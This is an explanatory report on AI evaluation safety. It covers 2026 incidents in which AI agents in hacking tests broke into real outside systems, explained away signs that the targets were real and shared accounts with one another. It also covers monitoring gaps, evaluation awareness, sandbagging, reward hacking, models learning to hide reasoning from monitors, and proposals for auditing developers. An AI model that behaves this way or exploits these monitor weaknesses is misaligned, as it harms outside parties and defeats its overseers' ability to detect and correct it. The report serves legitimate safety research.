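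AISI responded fastest of the three. On the morning of 28 July, a general security monitor flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre later that day, as Out-Law, a legal news service, reports. The activity had started on 25 July, and AISI caught it partly by luck, because the agent's use of Tor triggered the alert and there was no monitor on the evaluation itself.

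The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. An ordinary error bar on that figure would be wrong because the runs weren't independent. Runs at OpenAI weren't independent either, because one agent's discovery quickly became available to hundreds of others.

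### An operational failure or a misaligned model?

In its first report, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". This argument was reasonable, because the evaluators had told Claude to attack and had said it was offline, and realistic targets are normal in such tests. Anthropic also saw a hopeful pattern, because its newest model had stopped by itself after recognising that its target was real.

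A month later Anthropic still blamed poor operational security, but it also named two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. On 9 September Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

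The better evidence for this change comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted a model partway through a transcript, altered what it could see, and checked whether it acted differently. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet did not meaningfully reduce Mythos 5's attacks, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown single pieces of output from the incident without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The signs were therefore readable, but the model tended to explain them away when it was in the middle of the task.

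The same method undermined most of the hopeful pattern. The research model had stopped its attack, but when Anthropic restarted it, it continued attacking in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the test. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

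AISI's follow-up supports the same conclusion. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the institute's test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed the same problem, though less prominently. A simulation can't fully settle how a model would treat real people, because the model is right that the people in it are simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in such tests as important evidence, even when the model says it thinks it is in a simulation.

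Engineers who write postmortems rarely look for a single cause, and these incidents don't have one. Still, Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. That doesn't excuse the models' behavior, because a person hired to test a fictional company's security would be expected to stop on finding a real one. But it makes sense for evaluators to fix the sandbox first, because they can change it quickly, while a contractor or a government institute can't retrain someone else's model. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) also argues that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

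The label still affects how a company follows up on an incident. A company that calls an incident operational may close it once the network is sealed, without running the kind of experiments that exposed the models' reasoning. METR may help prevent this. Its agreement with Anthropic, which has an initial term of eight weeks, gives it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it, so it can examine the company's decisions as well as the models' behaviour.

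### Would the remedies have worked?

After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and says it follows them itself. OpenAI and AISI have adopted similar measures. Set against the three cases, each practice has a different gap:

| Practice | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
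| Check isolation before each evaluation | Only if the check had found unknown flaws | Yes | No, access was deliberate |
| Confirm that tasks are solvable | Probably | Possibly, since some targets were unreachable | Partly |
| State the scope as an instruction | Unknown | Probably for Opus 4.7, doubtful for Mythos 5 | Possibly |
| Monitor runs live | Probably | Probably | Probably, and sooner than the Tor alert |

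Under the first practice, a hacking test should run without internet access by default, with a connection only to the model itself, and someone should verify this before every evaluation. Partners should then have the model under test try to escape the sandbox by finding weaknesses in it, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. If the model succeeds, it should stop and report it. This is a sensible response to OpenAI's case, where the sandbox had passed its tests but contained flaws that nobody knew about. It is also an odd safety check, because it relies on the model to stop when told to, and it may miss a flaw that another copy finds on the thousandth run.

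It is hard to guarantee that every task can be solved, because the most informative tasks for a frontier model are often those that no model has solved yet. If OpenAI had dropped its 198 unsolved tasks, it could not have used the remaining 700 to show that a new model could do something its predecessors couldn't. A reference solution from a human expert would confirm that some tasks can be solved, but it would be expensive. OpenAI is also training models to report a broken task or stop safely, which would help with tasks that nobody can check. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that there was no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so working tasks would not have prevented all the misbehavior.

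Anthropic now advises partners to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has left a connection open, the instruction still applies but the statement is false, and a model that notices the contradiction may conclude that the internet it sees is fake. The change takes no extra work, but how much it helps probably depends on the model, given how differently Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 responded to signs that they should stop.

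Live monitoring can catch the widest range of faults because nobody has to foresee each one. Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test or unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. In retrospective tests, its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents. A separate monitor that reads transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led it to the same mistaken conclusion, that everything was simulated. A monitor that checks where network traffic goes would not have this weakness.

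### Who stops the run

OpenAI's monitors now page security staff and researchers at any hour for the most severe alerts. Responders are expected to pause the flagged activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on software that would end an evaluation when nobody responds.

Under the rule, a run should now stop when people are unsure, unless someone finds a good reason to continue. Previously, the run would have continued by default. But the rule might not have changed the decision of 27 June, because the people on call were not unsure. They had correctly traced the alert to a hacking test and thought that this explained it. For the rule to work, "false positive" has to mean that the agent stayed within its limits, not just that it belongs to the company. OpenAI is writing severity levels for this purpose, which will list behaviour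 such as unauthorised contact between agents and specify a response to each. It also plans to state who may pause a run and who may approve restarting it.

Restarting tests deserves as much care as stopping them, as the return to testing on 7 July showed. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests for about two months. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its evaluations. Internet access is no longer standard in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The drawback of a long pause is that nobody at the institute is measuring the abilities that make these tests necessary.

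Government guidance has so far helped potential victims more than evaluators. UK AISI notes that the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies have called for organisations to get basic security right. This advice is relevant because Claude got into real systems through weak passwords and other basic flaws. The International Network's guidance of 23 July, however, doesn't cover agents like those in these incidents.

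UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) addresses developers more directly. It argues that risks now emerge during development, before any release, and that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. AISI wants to develop better practices with companies and bodies such as its American counterpart, and hopes these will later inform formal technical standards. AISI says it is not trying to impose requirements, so for now an evaluator that ignores the lessons of the July incidents would mainly be accountable to the developer whose model it tests.

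### Does an error budget make sense here?

Suppose Anthropic had set a reliability target of 99.99% for its hacking tests, which would be strict for an online service. Over 141,006 runs, that target would allow 14 failures. The first search found six break-ins, so under an error budget the company could have had eight more without needing to slow down.

This is the wrong answer, and better arithmetic wouldn't fix it. A service's users accept occasional failures because they get something in return and can leave. The companies that Claude broke into had not agreed to be part of a test, and two didn't know it had happened. The harm also varies too much to count each failure as one unit. A run that scans a stranger's website and a run that steals a security company's login details would use the same share of the budget. A failure in one run can also cause failures in others, as happened through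 the shared notes and accounts.

The only defensible allowance for harm to outsiders is therefore zero. Nobody can promise that such harm will never occur, so a zero allowance means that one case is enough to stop the tests until the evaluators understand it. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all did roughly this in July, but only after their models had acted against outsiders.

An error budget makes more sense for the faults that come before any harm: a sandbox with an unintended open connection, a blocked attempt to leave the sandbox, an impossible task, or an alert that nobody answers in time. These faults are frequent and mild enough for a budget to work. Suppose an evaluator does 100,000 runs a year and one in 1,000 has an open connection by mistake. If the model attacks a real system in a fifth of those 100 runs and the monitor misses one attack in 20, the evaluator should expect one undetected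 attack a year. Halving the number of open connections would halve that figure, and the team could see its progress within months, without waiting for an attack to harm someone.

The estimate assumes that the monitor's misses are unrelated to what makes the model attack. If the model's reasoning misleads the monitor every time, as it did in Anthropic's retrospective test, all 20 attacks get through. The evaluator would see few alerts and plenty of budget left, so the team would also have to stage its own attacks to check whether the monitor still detects them.

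## What changes when the system under test can recognise the test?

Staged attacks test whether a monitor works, but most safety evaluations test the model itself. They assume that the model behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. Software testers make the same assumption about programs but seldom need to state it. A sorting function can't distinguish a tester's list from a customer's, so if it sorts a thousand varied lists correctly, a programmer can expect it to sort the next customer's list correctly too.

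Software testing assumes that a program behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Ordinary programs sometimes break this assumption by accident. For example, some bugs vanish when a programmer attaches a debugger, because the debugger slows the program down and changes the order in which its parts run. A language model can break the assumption in a less accidental way. Its training data usually includes descriptions of benchmarks, so it may recognise that a prompt combining a fictional company, a practice network and a secret string is a test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

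### Which way the score moves

Recognising a test changes a model's score only if the model behaves differently as a result. Suppose a model sabotages its user's work in 4% of real sessions, but recognises 90% of tests and never sabotages work in those. Evaluators will measure a rate of about 0.4%. In 100 runs, they have a 67% chance of seeing no sabotage (0.996¹⁰⁰), in which case the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3%, below the true rate. Even 50,000 runs would only give them a more precise estimate of 0.4%, a tenth of the true rate.

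The bias can also run the other way. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, point out that a model may behave badly in a test because it has detected that nothing there has real consequences. (In the 2026 incidents, some models applied the same reasoning to systems that were real.)

A model sandbags when it deliberately scores lower than it could. For example, if a model that could break into 25% of the practice networks recognises the test in half of its runs and fails those on purpose, it scores 12.5%, well under the developer's 20% threshold. A model would need a reason to do this, such as expecting that a high score will lead the developer to retrain it or hold back its release.

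A test score can reveal clumsy sandbagging. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing yields about 25 correct answers, with a standard error of 4.3. A model that scores 10 is about 3.5 standard errors below chance, so it very probably identified many of the correct answers and avoided them. A model that sandbagged more carefully would score about 25, the same as one that was guessing.

Reward hacking usually raises a model's score on an ability test. Recognising the test can make reward hacking easier, because the model can then search for the answer key. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report about Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp, a web-browsing benchmark, as an example.

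| | Score for a dangerous ability | Score for good behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | Either way, depending on what the model does with it | Usually too good, sometimes too bad |
| Sandbagging | Too low | Seldom applies |
| Reward hacking | Too high | Too good, if the grader rewards appearances |

These errors can offset each other. If cheating adds five points to a score and sandbagging removes five, the score is right by luck, and a team that disqualifies only the cheating will make the score less accurate.

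### How often models recognise tests, and how often they mention it

The easiest way to measure evaluation awareness is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". AI companies report the rate of such remarks in the documents that accompany new models. This rate depends a lot on what counts as a remark. The rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts hedged comments and any mention of a simulated environment, whereas Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, told their grader to choose the lower category when unsure, so the two papers' rates are not comparable.

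A bigger problem is that a model can recognise a test and not mention it. The UK's AISI compared two Claude models in both ways, and Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, give the results:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the test unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

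The drop of about four-fifths in remarks, shown in the first row, is not evidence that the newer model was less aware. The second row, which comes from asking the model, suggests that awareness more than tripled. But the question itself may give the model the idea, so the second row doesn't establish what Opus 4.6 had noticed while it was working.

Li and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure test awareness by questioning the models. They collected 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real use, including coding sessions and ordinary chats, and had 12 models classify each as one or the other. Each model answered up to five questions about a record, such as whether anyone would suffer if the answer were subtly wrong. They chose the questions separately for each model, because a fixed set could make a model look much less aware than it was.

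They report the result as AUROC, the same measure as the app store's AUC. Here it is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.89, and the lowest score was 0.76. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83 at OpenAI and from 0.76 to 0.87 at Google. Anthropic's rose from 0.76 to 0.89, but the first score is for Haiku, the company's small model, so some of the rise may reflect size rather than progress.

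A score of 0.89 is far from perfect recognition, but a cautious model could still exploit it. Suppose the model rates how real each session looks, and its ratings for tests and for real sessions form two bell curves of equal width. If it misbehaves only when a session looks more real than 99% of tests do, it would misbehave in about 28% of real sessions. Evaluators who ran 1,000 tests should see around ten bad runs, which is enough to raise an alarm if someone reads them, but they would underestimate the rate in real sessions by a factor of about 28.

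Measured awareness also depends on which question the model is asked. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind some coding and office tasks, it classed at most 5% of them as tests, but when they asked where the same tasks had come from, it classed over 89% as tests. The writing style of the AI in the record also mattered. All the judges rated real sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, and the identity of the model in the session explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like real sessions seemed, which is enough to change which models rank as most aware. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has verified. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when it was told that no outside observer would see its answers.

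### Looking inside the model

When a model doesn't say whether it recognises a test, researchers can look for signs in its internal activity. Heidari and colleagues examined six models whose inner workings are open to researchers. They took 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a real user or an evaluator, and calculated the average difference in each model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They used this difference as a direction and scored how test-like a new prompt was by its position along it. At the best layer of every model, the score separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7.

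However, at most 6.1% of any model's answers contained a sign of test awareness, and the internal score for a prompt was almost useless for predicting which ones. The researchers had copies of two Olmo models from several stages of training. In the larger model, the share of answers with such a sign rose from 0.9% before instruction training to 6.1% in the final reasoning version.

An AUROC above 0.7 doesn't show that the internal score detects silent awareness. Benchmark questions differ from users' messages in topic, style and length, and the score could reflect those differences even if the model hasn't concluded that it is being tested. To check, a researcher would need to know for each prompt whether the model had recognised the test.

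Donnelly and colleagues tried to create such a record. They trained a copy of Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They fine-tuned it first on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models with this habit, then on examples edited to remove the telltale reasoning. They then tried three kinds of interpretability tool, including ten probes like the one above, but none could reliably predict the symbol from earlier activations.

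The symbol is an imperfect label. When the prompt identified the model as one of the invented family, the model used § in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions, but in only 5% of its answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench. Adding to the prompt that the session was an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94%, as one would hope. But in a test of whether agents turn against their employer, the symbol's rate stayed below 1% even with that announcement. The tools may therefore have failed partly because the label was noisy. Even so, the model was relying on fairly obvious cues, and a developer trying to certify that a frontier model has no silent awareness would face a harder problem with the same tools.

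### Does recognising a test change what the model does?

A model can say that it is being tested and still behave as it would have otherwise. Apollo Research's evaluation of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI describes, shows how hard this is to interpret. Apollo set up a situation in which the model understood that high scores might lead the company to remove its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. But in 52% of the runs with this incentive to underperform, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the runs without the incentive.

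GPT-5.5 may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may have recognised a test for sandbagging and given the answers that such a test rewards. The scores would be the same either way. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model often remarked that it was being tested, which made the results seem unreliable.

Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Aranguri and Bloom in which models that mentioned a test often behaved more safely. This correlation doesn't establish that recognising the test caused the safer behaviour. A crude scenario, such as an email that practically invites the model to blackmail someone, is easy to recognise as a test and may also be easy to resist, so remarks about testing and safe behaviour could occur together even if awareness had no effect.

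Researchers therefore try to change only the model's awareness that it may be in a test. They might take a run in which the model wrote "this may be a test" and let the model continue from that point 200 times with the sentence deleted and 200 times with it left in. If the model acted covertly in 10% of the continuations without the sentence and 4% of those with it, the 6-point difference would be about 2.4 times its standard error, which is reasonable evidence that the thought made the model less likely to act covertly.

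Real experiments of this general kind disagree:

- Schoen and co-authors added and removed such reasoning and found that it changed how often models took covert actions.
- Knecht and co-authors did much the same with openly available reasoning models, and found small effects at most.
- Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal activations instead. Safety-related behaviour changed, but by different amounts and in different directions from one model to the next.
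- Anthropic suppressed the awareness of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in scenarios designed to tempt it. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), this made misaligned actions more likely in some cases.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the methods. Deleting a sentence may leave the model's recognition of the test in place, which would make the effect of recognition look too small. Deckenbach and co-authors found that models trained on knowledge of how evaluations work could score as safer without ever mentioning an evaluation. Altering activations, by contrast, can disturb much besides awareness. When Heidari and colleagues altered Qwen3-32B's activations strongly enough, it sometimes returned nothing. Their intervention made several models talk more about tests, but the researchers measured only what the models said, so the result is not evidence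 that the models acted differently.

I think it would be a mistake to average these results into a correction factor.

The effect of recognising the test seems to be real in some frontier models and slight in some open ones, so evaluators have to measure it for each model and test.

A model could also behave well in tests without ever classifying them as tests, if it always reasons about what a grader would reward. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario, whether the model is in training, in a test or in real use. OpenAI warns that such reasoning may not stay visible in what the model writes.

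### How repairing a failed check can spoil it

When a regression test fails, a programmer fixes the bug and can keep using the test. With a trained model, the same routine can ruin the test. Suppose a model commits sabotage in 8 of 100 test scenarios, and the developer trains it on those scenarios until it passes them all. The model may have lost its tendency to sabotage, or it may have learned to recognise the scenarios. The new score of 100 out of 100 fits either explanation, and because the developer trained on the scenarios, they can no longer be used to tell which is right.

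The same thing can happen to a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. If the model is penalised whenever the monitor finds talk of cheating, it can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about it. Light training of this kind can improve behaviour, but in an OpenAI experiment, models under enough of this pressure learned to hide their intentions. *The Most Forbidden Technique* discusses this experiment and argues that developers should train on the final output and never on the method they use to detect misbehaviour.

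In October 2026 Google published estimates of this effect in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). They come from an existing small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often the relevant terms appeared. Anyone watching only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

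As a rough calculation, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in some initial period, and that shortcuts then increased in line with those features, to 1,260. The shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801. A monitor that caught every mention would therefore have shown a 10% fall in shortcuts when the total had risen by 26%.

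Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which makes the penalty a much more likely cause than training in general. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model.

Developers can do better by fixing the cause, such as faulty tasks that reward shortcuts, and by keeping some checks entirely out of training. Even those checks become less reliable with use. If a company trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that looks best on a private check, it selects for models that pass the check, even though it never trained on it.

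### Cars and malware that recognised their tests

Software engineering has at least one famous precedent for a system that recognises its test. Until 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software recognised the official emissions test. In the laboratory a car stands on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used the steering position, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure to identify these conditions. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. Volkswagen eventually said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

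Better laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed the deception. Researchers at West Virginia University fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary roads. Their 2014 report found that two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so neither the equipment nor the difficulty of road driving could explain the result. Volkswagen offered technical excuses and a software update, but California's regulator still found excess emissions in the updated cars. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

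Malware is a more routine case. Security companies run suspicious programs in a sandbox to see what they do. Many malicious programs check for signs of a sandbox, such as virtual machine drivers or a mouse that never moves, and behave harmlessly if they find any. Analysts respond by making sandboxes look more like ordinary computers and by comparing a program's behaviour in different environments. In 2014, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara ran 110,005 malware samples on real hardware and in several kinds of analysis system, and flagged 5,835 whose behaviour differed between them.

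AI evaluators can make the same comparison by running one task with and without the signs of a test. They need many more runs, because a model's behaviour varies between runs even when the setting stays the same. They would need roughly 770 runs in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between misbehaviour rates of 1% and 3%.

Hiding the tests only partly works for AI models. Volkswagen's software could recognise the emissions test because its driving pattern was published. Keeping tasks private stops a model from recognising a particular question, but not from recognising the style. For example, a task with a new fictional company and a new secret string still looks like a hacking test.

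Road measurements have a closer equivalent in tests that use real conversations. OpenAI researchers have taken such conversations, removed the AI's last reply and had a new model write its own. This lets evaluators study the new model's behaviour before release in situations that real users created. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after they replaced the last nine messages, so a new model might still detect something odd. The method also suits chats better than long tasks, in which each action changes the model's next input. After release, a company can monitor real use directly if it keeps and reviews suitable records.

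The biggest difference from both precedents is that people deliberately wrote those programs to behave differently under test. Investigators could look for the code that recognised the test, and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017, and two of its employees went to prison in the United States. In a language model, the same tendency can emerge from training without anyone wanting it. Developers cannot remove it by deleting a line of code, and criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that nobody intended. The tendency may also change with the next version, so finding no difference between one model's tested and untested behaviour is weak evidence about its successor.

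Waiting for evidence from use was also more tolerable with cars than it would be with AI models. Excess nitrogen oxides do serious harm, but the harm builds up over millions of journeys, and any one of them can reveal the fault. A model that sabotages something important once a year would leave nothing to measure on most days. For dangerous abilities, there may be no equivalent of a road test, because the use that would reveal whether a model can help make a weapon is the event evaluators are trying to prevent.

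## Should evaluators be licensed, accredited or audited?

Nobody can check most findings about dangerous abilities against what happens in use, so anyone who relies on one has to trust the people who produced it. Patients similarly have to trust surgeons and blood tests, and they rely on outside bodies to vouch for both. The bodies that vouch for surgeons work quite differently from those that vouch for blood tests, but people who call for "AI auditors" tend not to distinguish between the two.

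### A person, a laboratory, a product or a company

A licence, like a Professional Engineer's, permits a person to do a certain kind of work. Accreditation is an outside body's confirmation, after an inspection, that a testing laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests. Certification is the approval of a product, as when the FAA approves an aircraft design. An audit checks whether a company's statements about itself are true and whether its practices meet a standard.

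In the invented test of twelve practice networks, each would look at something different:

| | What it would check | Whom it would hold responsible | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing a person | Whether the analyst knows that runs on one network aren't independent, and reports the backup file | The analyst who signs the finding | Managers who ignore the finding |
| Accrediting a laboratory | Whether the team confirms that tasks are solvable, seals its sandbox, and keeps transcripts and versions | The organisation that ran the test | Whether practice networks predict real break-ins |
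| Certifying a product | Whether this version of the model, with its safeguards, meets a safety standard | The developer, and the body that issued the certificate | The better harness and bigger budget that customers use later |
| Auditing a company | Whether managers saw the 15%, followed their own policy, and have other models that nobody tested | The developer's management | Faults in the test, unless the auditor reruns it |

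Accrediting laboratories probably depends least on the underlying science. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to keep records that would let someone repeat a test under nearly the same conditions, to estimate the uncertainty of its measurements and, where it can, to compare its results with those of other laboratories. A version for AI evaluators could start from the details that OpenAI wants in every outside report, such as the exact claim, the budget and the checks for cheating. An inspector could pick ten past reports, ask for the transcripts behind them and see what was missing, without judging how dangerous the models were.

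Evaluators hold other people's secrets, so an inspector could also check their security. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its API keys (a code that lets a program use a model) and used up a lot of credit. In May others probed its servers and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both cases as near misses and spent more on security. An inspection might also have led someone to test whether Irregular's hacking tests for Anthropic were really offline.

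### Why companies should not check their own work

Miles Brundage of the nonprofit AVERI and 47 co-authors published the fullest proposal for auditing the companies themselves, *Frontier AI Auditing*, in January 2026. They want auditors to have deep access to non-public information.

Brundage and his co-authors give two arguments against letting AI developers check themselves. First, developers don't fully understand the risks of what they build, and close-knit teams easily talk themselves out of doubts. Second, companies want to launch quickly, which puts pressure on their safety staff to narrow an assessment or sign it off early. They cite the 737 MAX as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. They also note that British and American government testers found problems in AI models that the developers then fixed before release. This shows that outside testing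 can help, but not how much it would find in general.

Companies can't safely publish all the evidence, so somebody has to review it in confidence and report a conclusion that others can rely on, as accountants do with company finances.

I think the paper's best argument is for examining a whole company instead of certifying its models one by one. An auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company's overall risk, which the paper calls an abstraction error. For example, the public model may have good safeguards while staff use a more capable one with fewer. Someone may switch on a new tool after the test. Or the company may guard its public service well but store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) carelessly, so a thief could copy them and run the model without safeguards. Apollo Research similarly argues that many risks depend as much on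 the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

Some of the paper's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work or influence if the proposal succeeded. They are also among the few people who have tried to do such assessments, so it made sense to include them.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who spends three weeks with a model can't promise as much as one who spends three years inside the company. The paper therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell readers how far they can trust an audit's conclusions:

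| Level | Length and rough cost | Access needed | What an auditor could still miss | Feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, its written reasoning, the ability to switch some safeguards off, a few internal documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out; undisclosed models | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, computing records, records of decisions, staff interviews | Problems in parts nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
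| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything about every model, training data, internal messages about safety, the right to examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company, snap inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 |

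At AAL-1 the auditor mostly takes the company's word. The paper counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level. METR says Anthropic gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for that review. At AAL-2 the auditor would rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations and check that customers get the model that was tested. These checks can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but an auditor needs AAL-3 or AAL-4 to have much chance of catching a company determined to deceive.

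Brundage and his co-authors recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 was infeasible. To rule out a secret training run, for example, an auditor has to account for all of a company's computing, which nobody can do reliably. At AAL-4, the chips would have to produce proof of what they had been running, and auditors would take some of them apart to look for tampering. The dates in the table assumed that large investments would begin soon, and Brundage and his co-authors described their cost estimates as very uncertain.

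### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving METR staff "employee-like access". Six of them have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and the company encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish.

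Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture among these categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

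METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's own contribution to research explained most of the acceleration. The chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused to hand over the unredacted version because the missing information could help other developers go faster. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee might have read the full report in confidence, but a voluntary arrangement gives Parliament no way to insist on this.

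OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September, but the programme OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length. Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not happened during internal use, and that reasoning behind it would be detectable. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitors. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. Transluce will review the alignment evaluations.

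The terms leave OpenAI with a good deal of control. It approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. It can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders have the least chance of discovering those models' risks. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside management will see them, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined.

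Apollo's agreement doesn't let OpenAI remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but OpenAI can ask to redact the evidence behind it. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. OpenAI has also set "responsible disclosure" periods, so it can ask assessors to delay publication.

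Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance.

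Under the paper's scheme, auditors need internal messages only at AAL-3 and above, so an AAL-2 audit could still be useful without Slack access. But an auditor who needs permission to talk to most staff is not much like an employee, and Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

### What governments require

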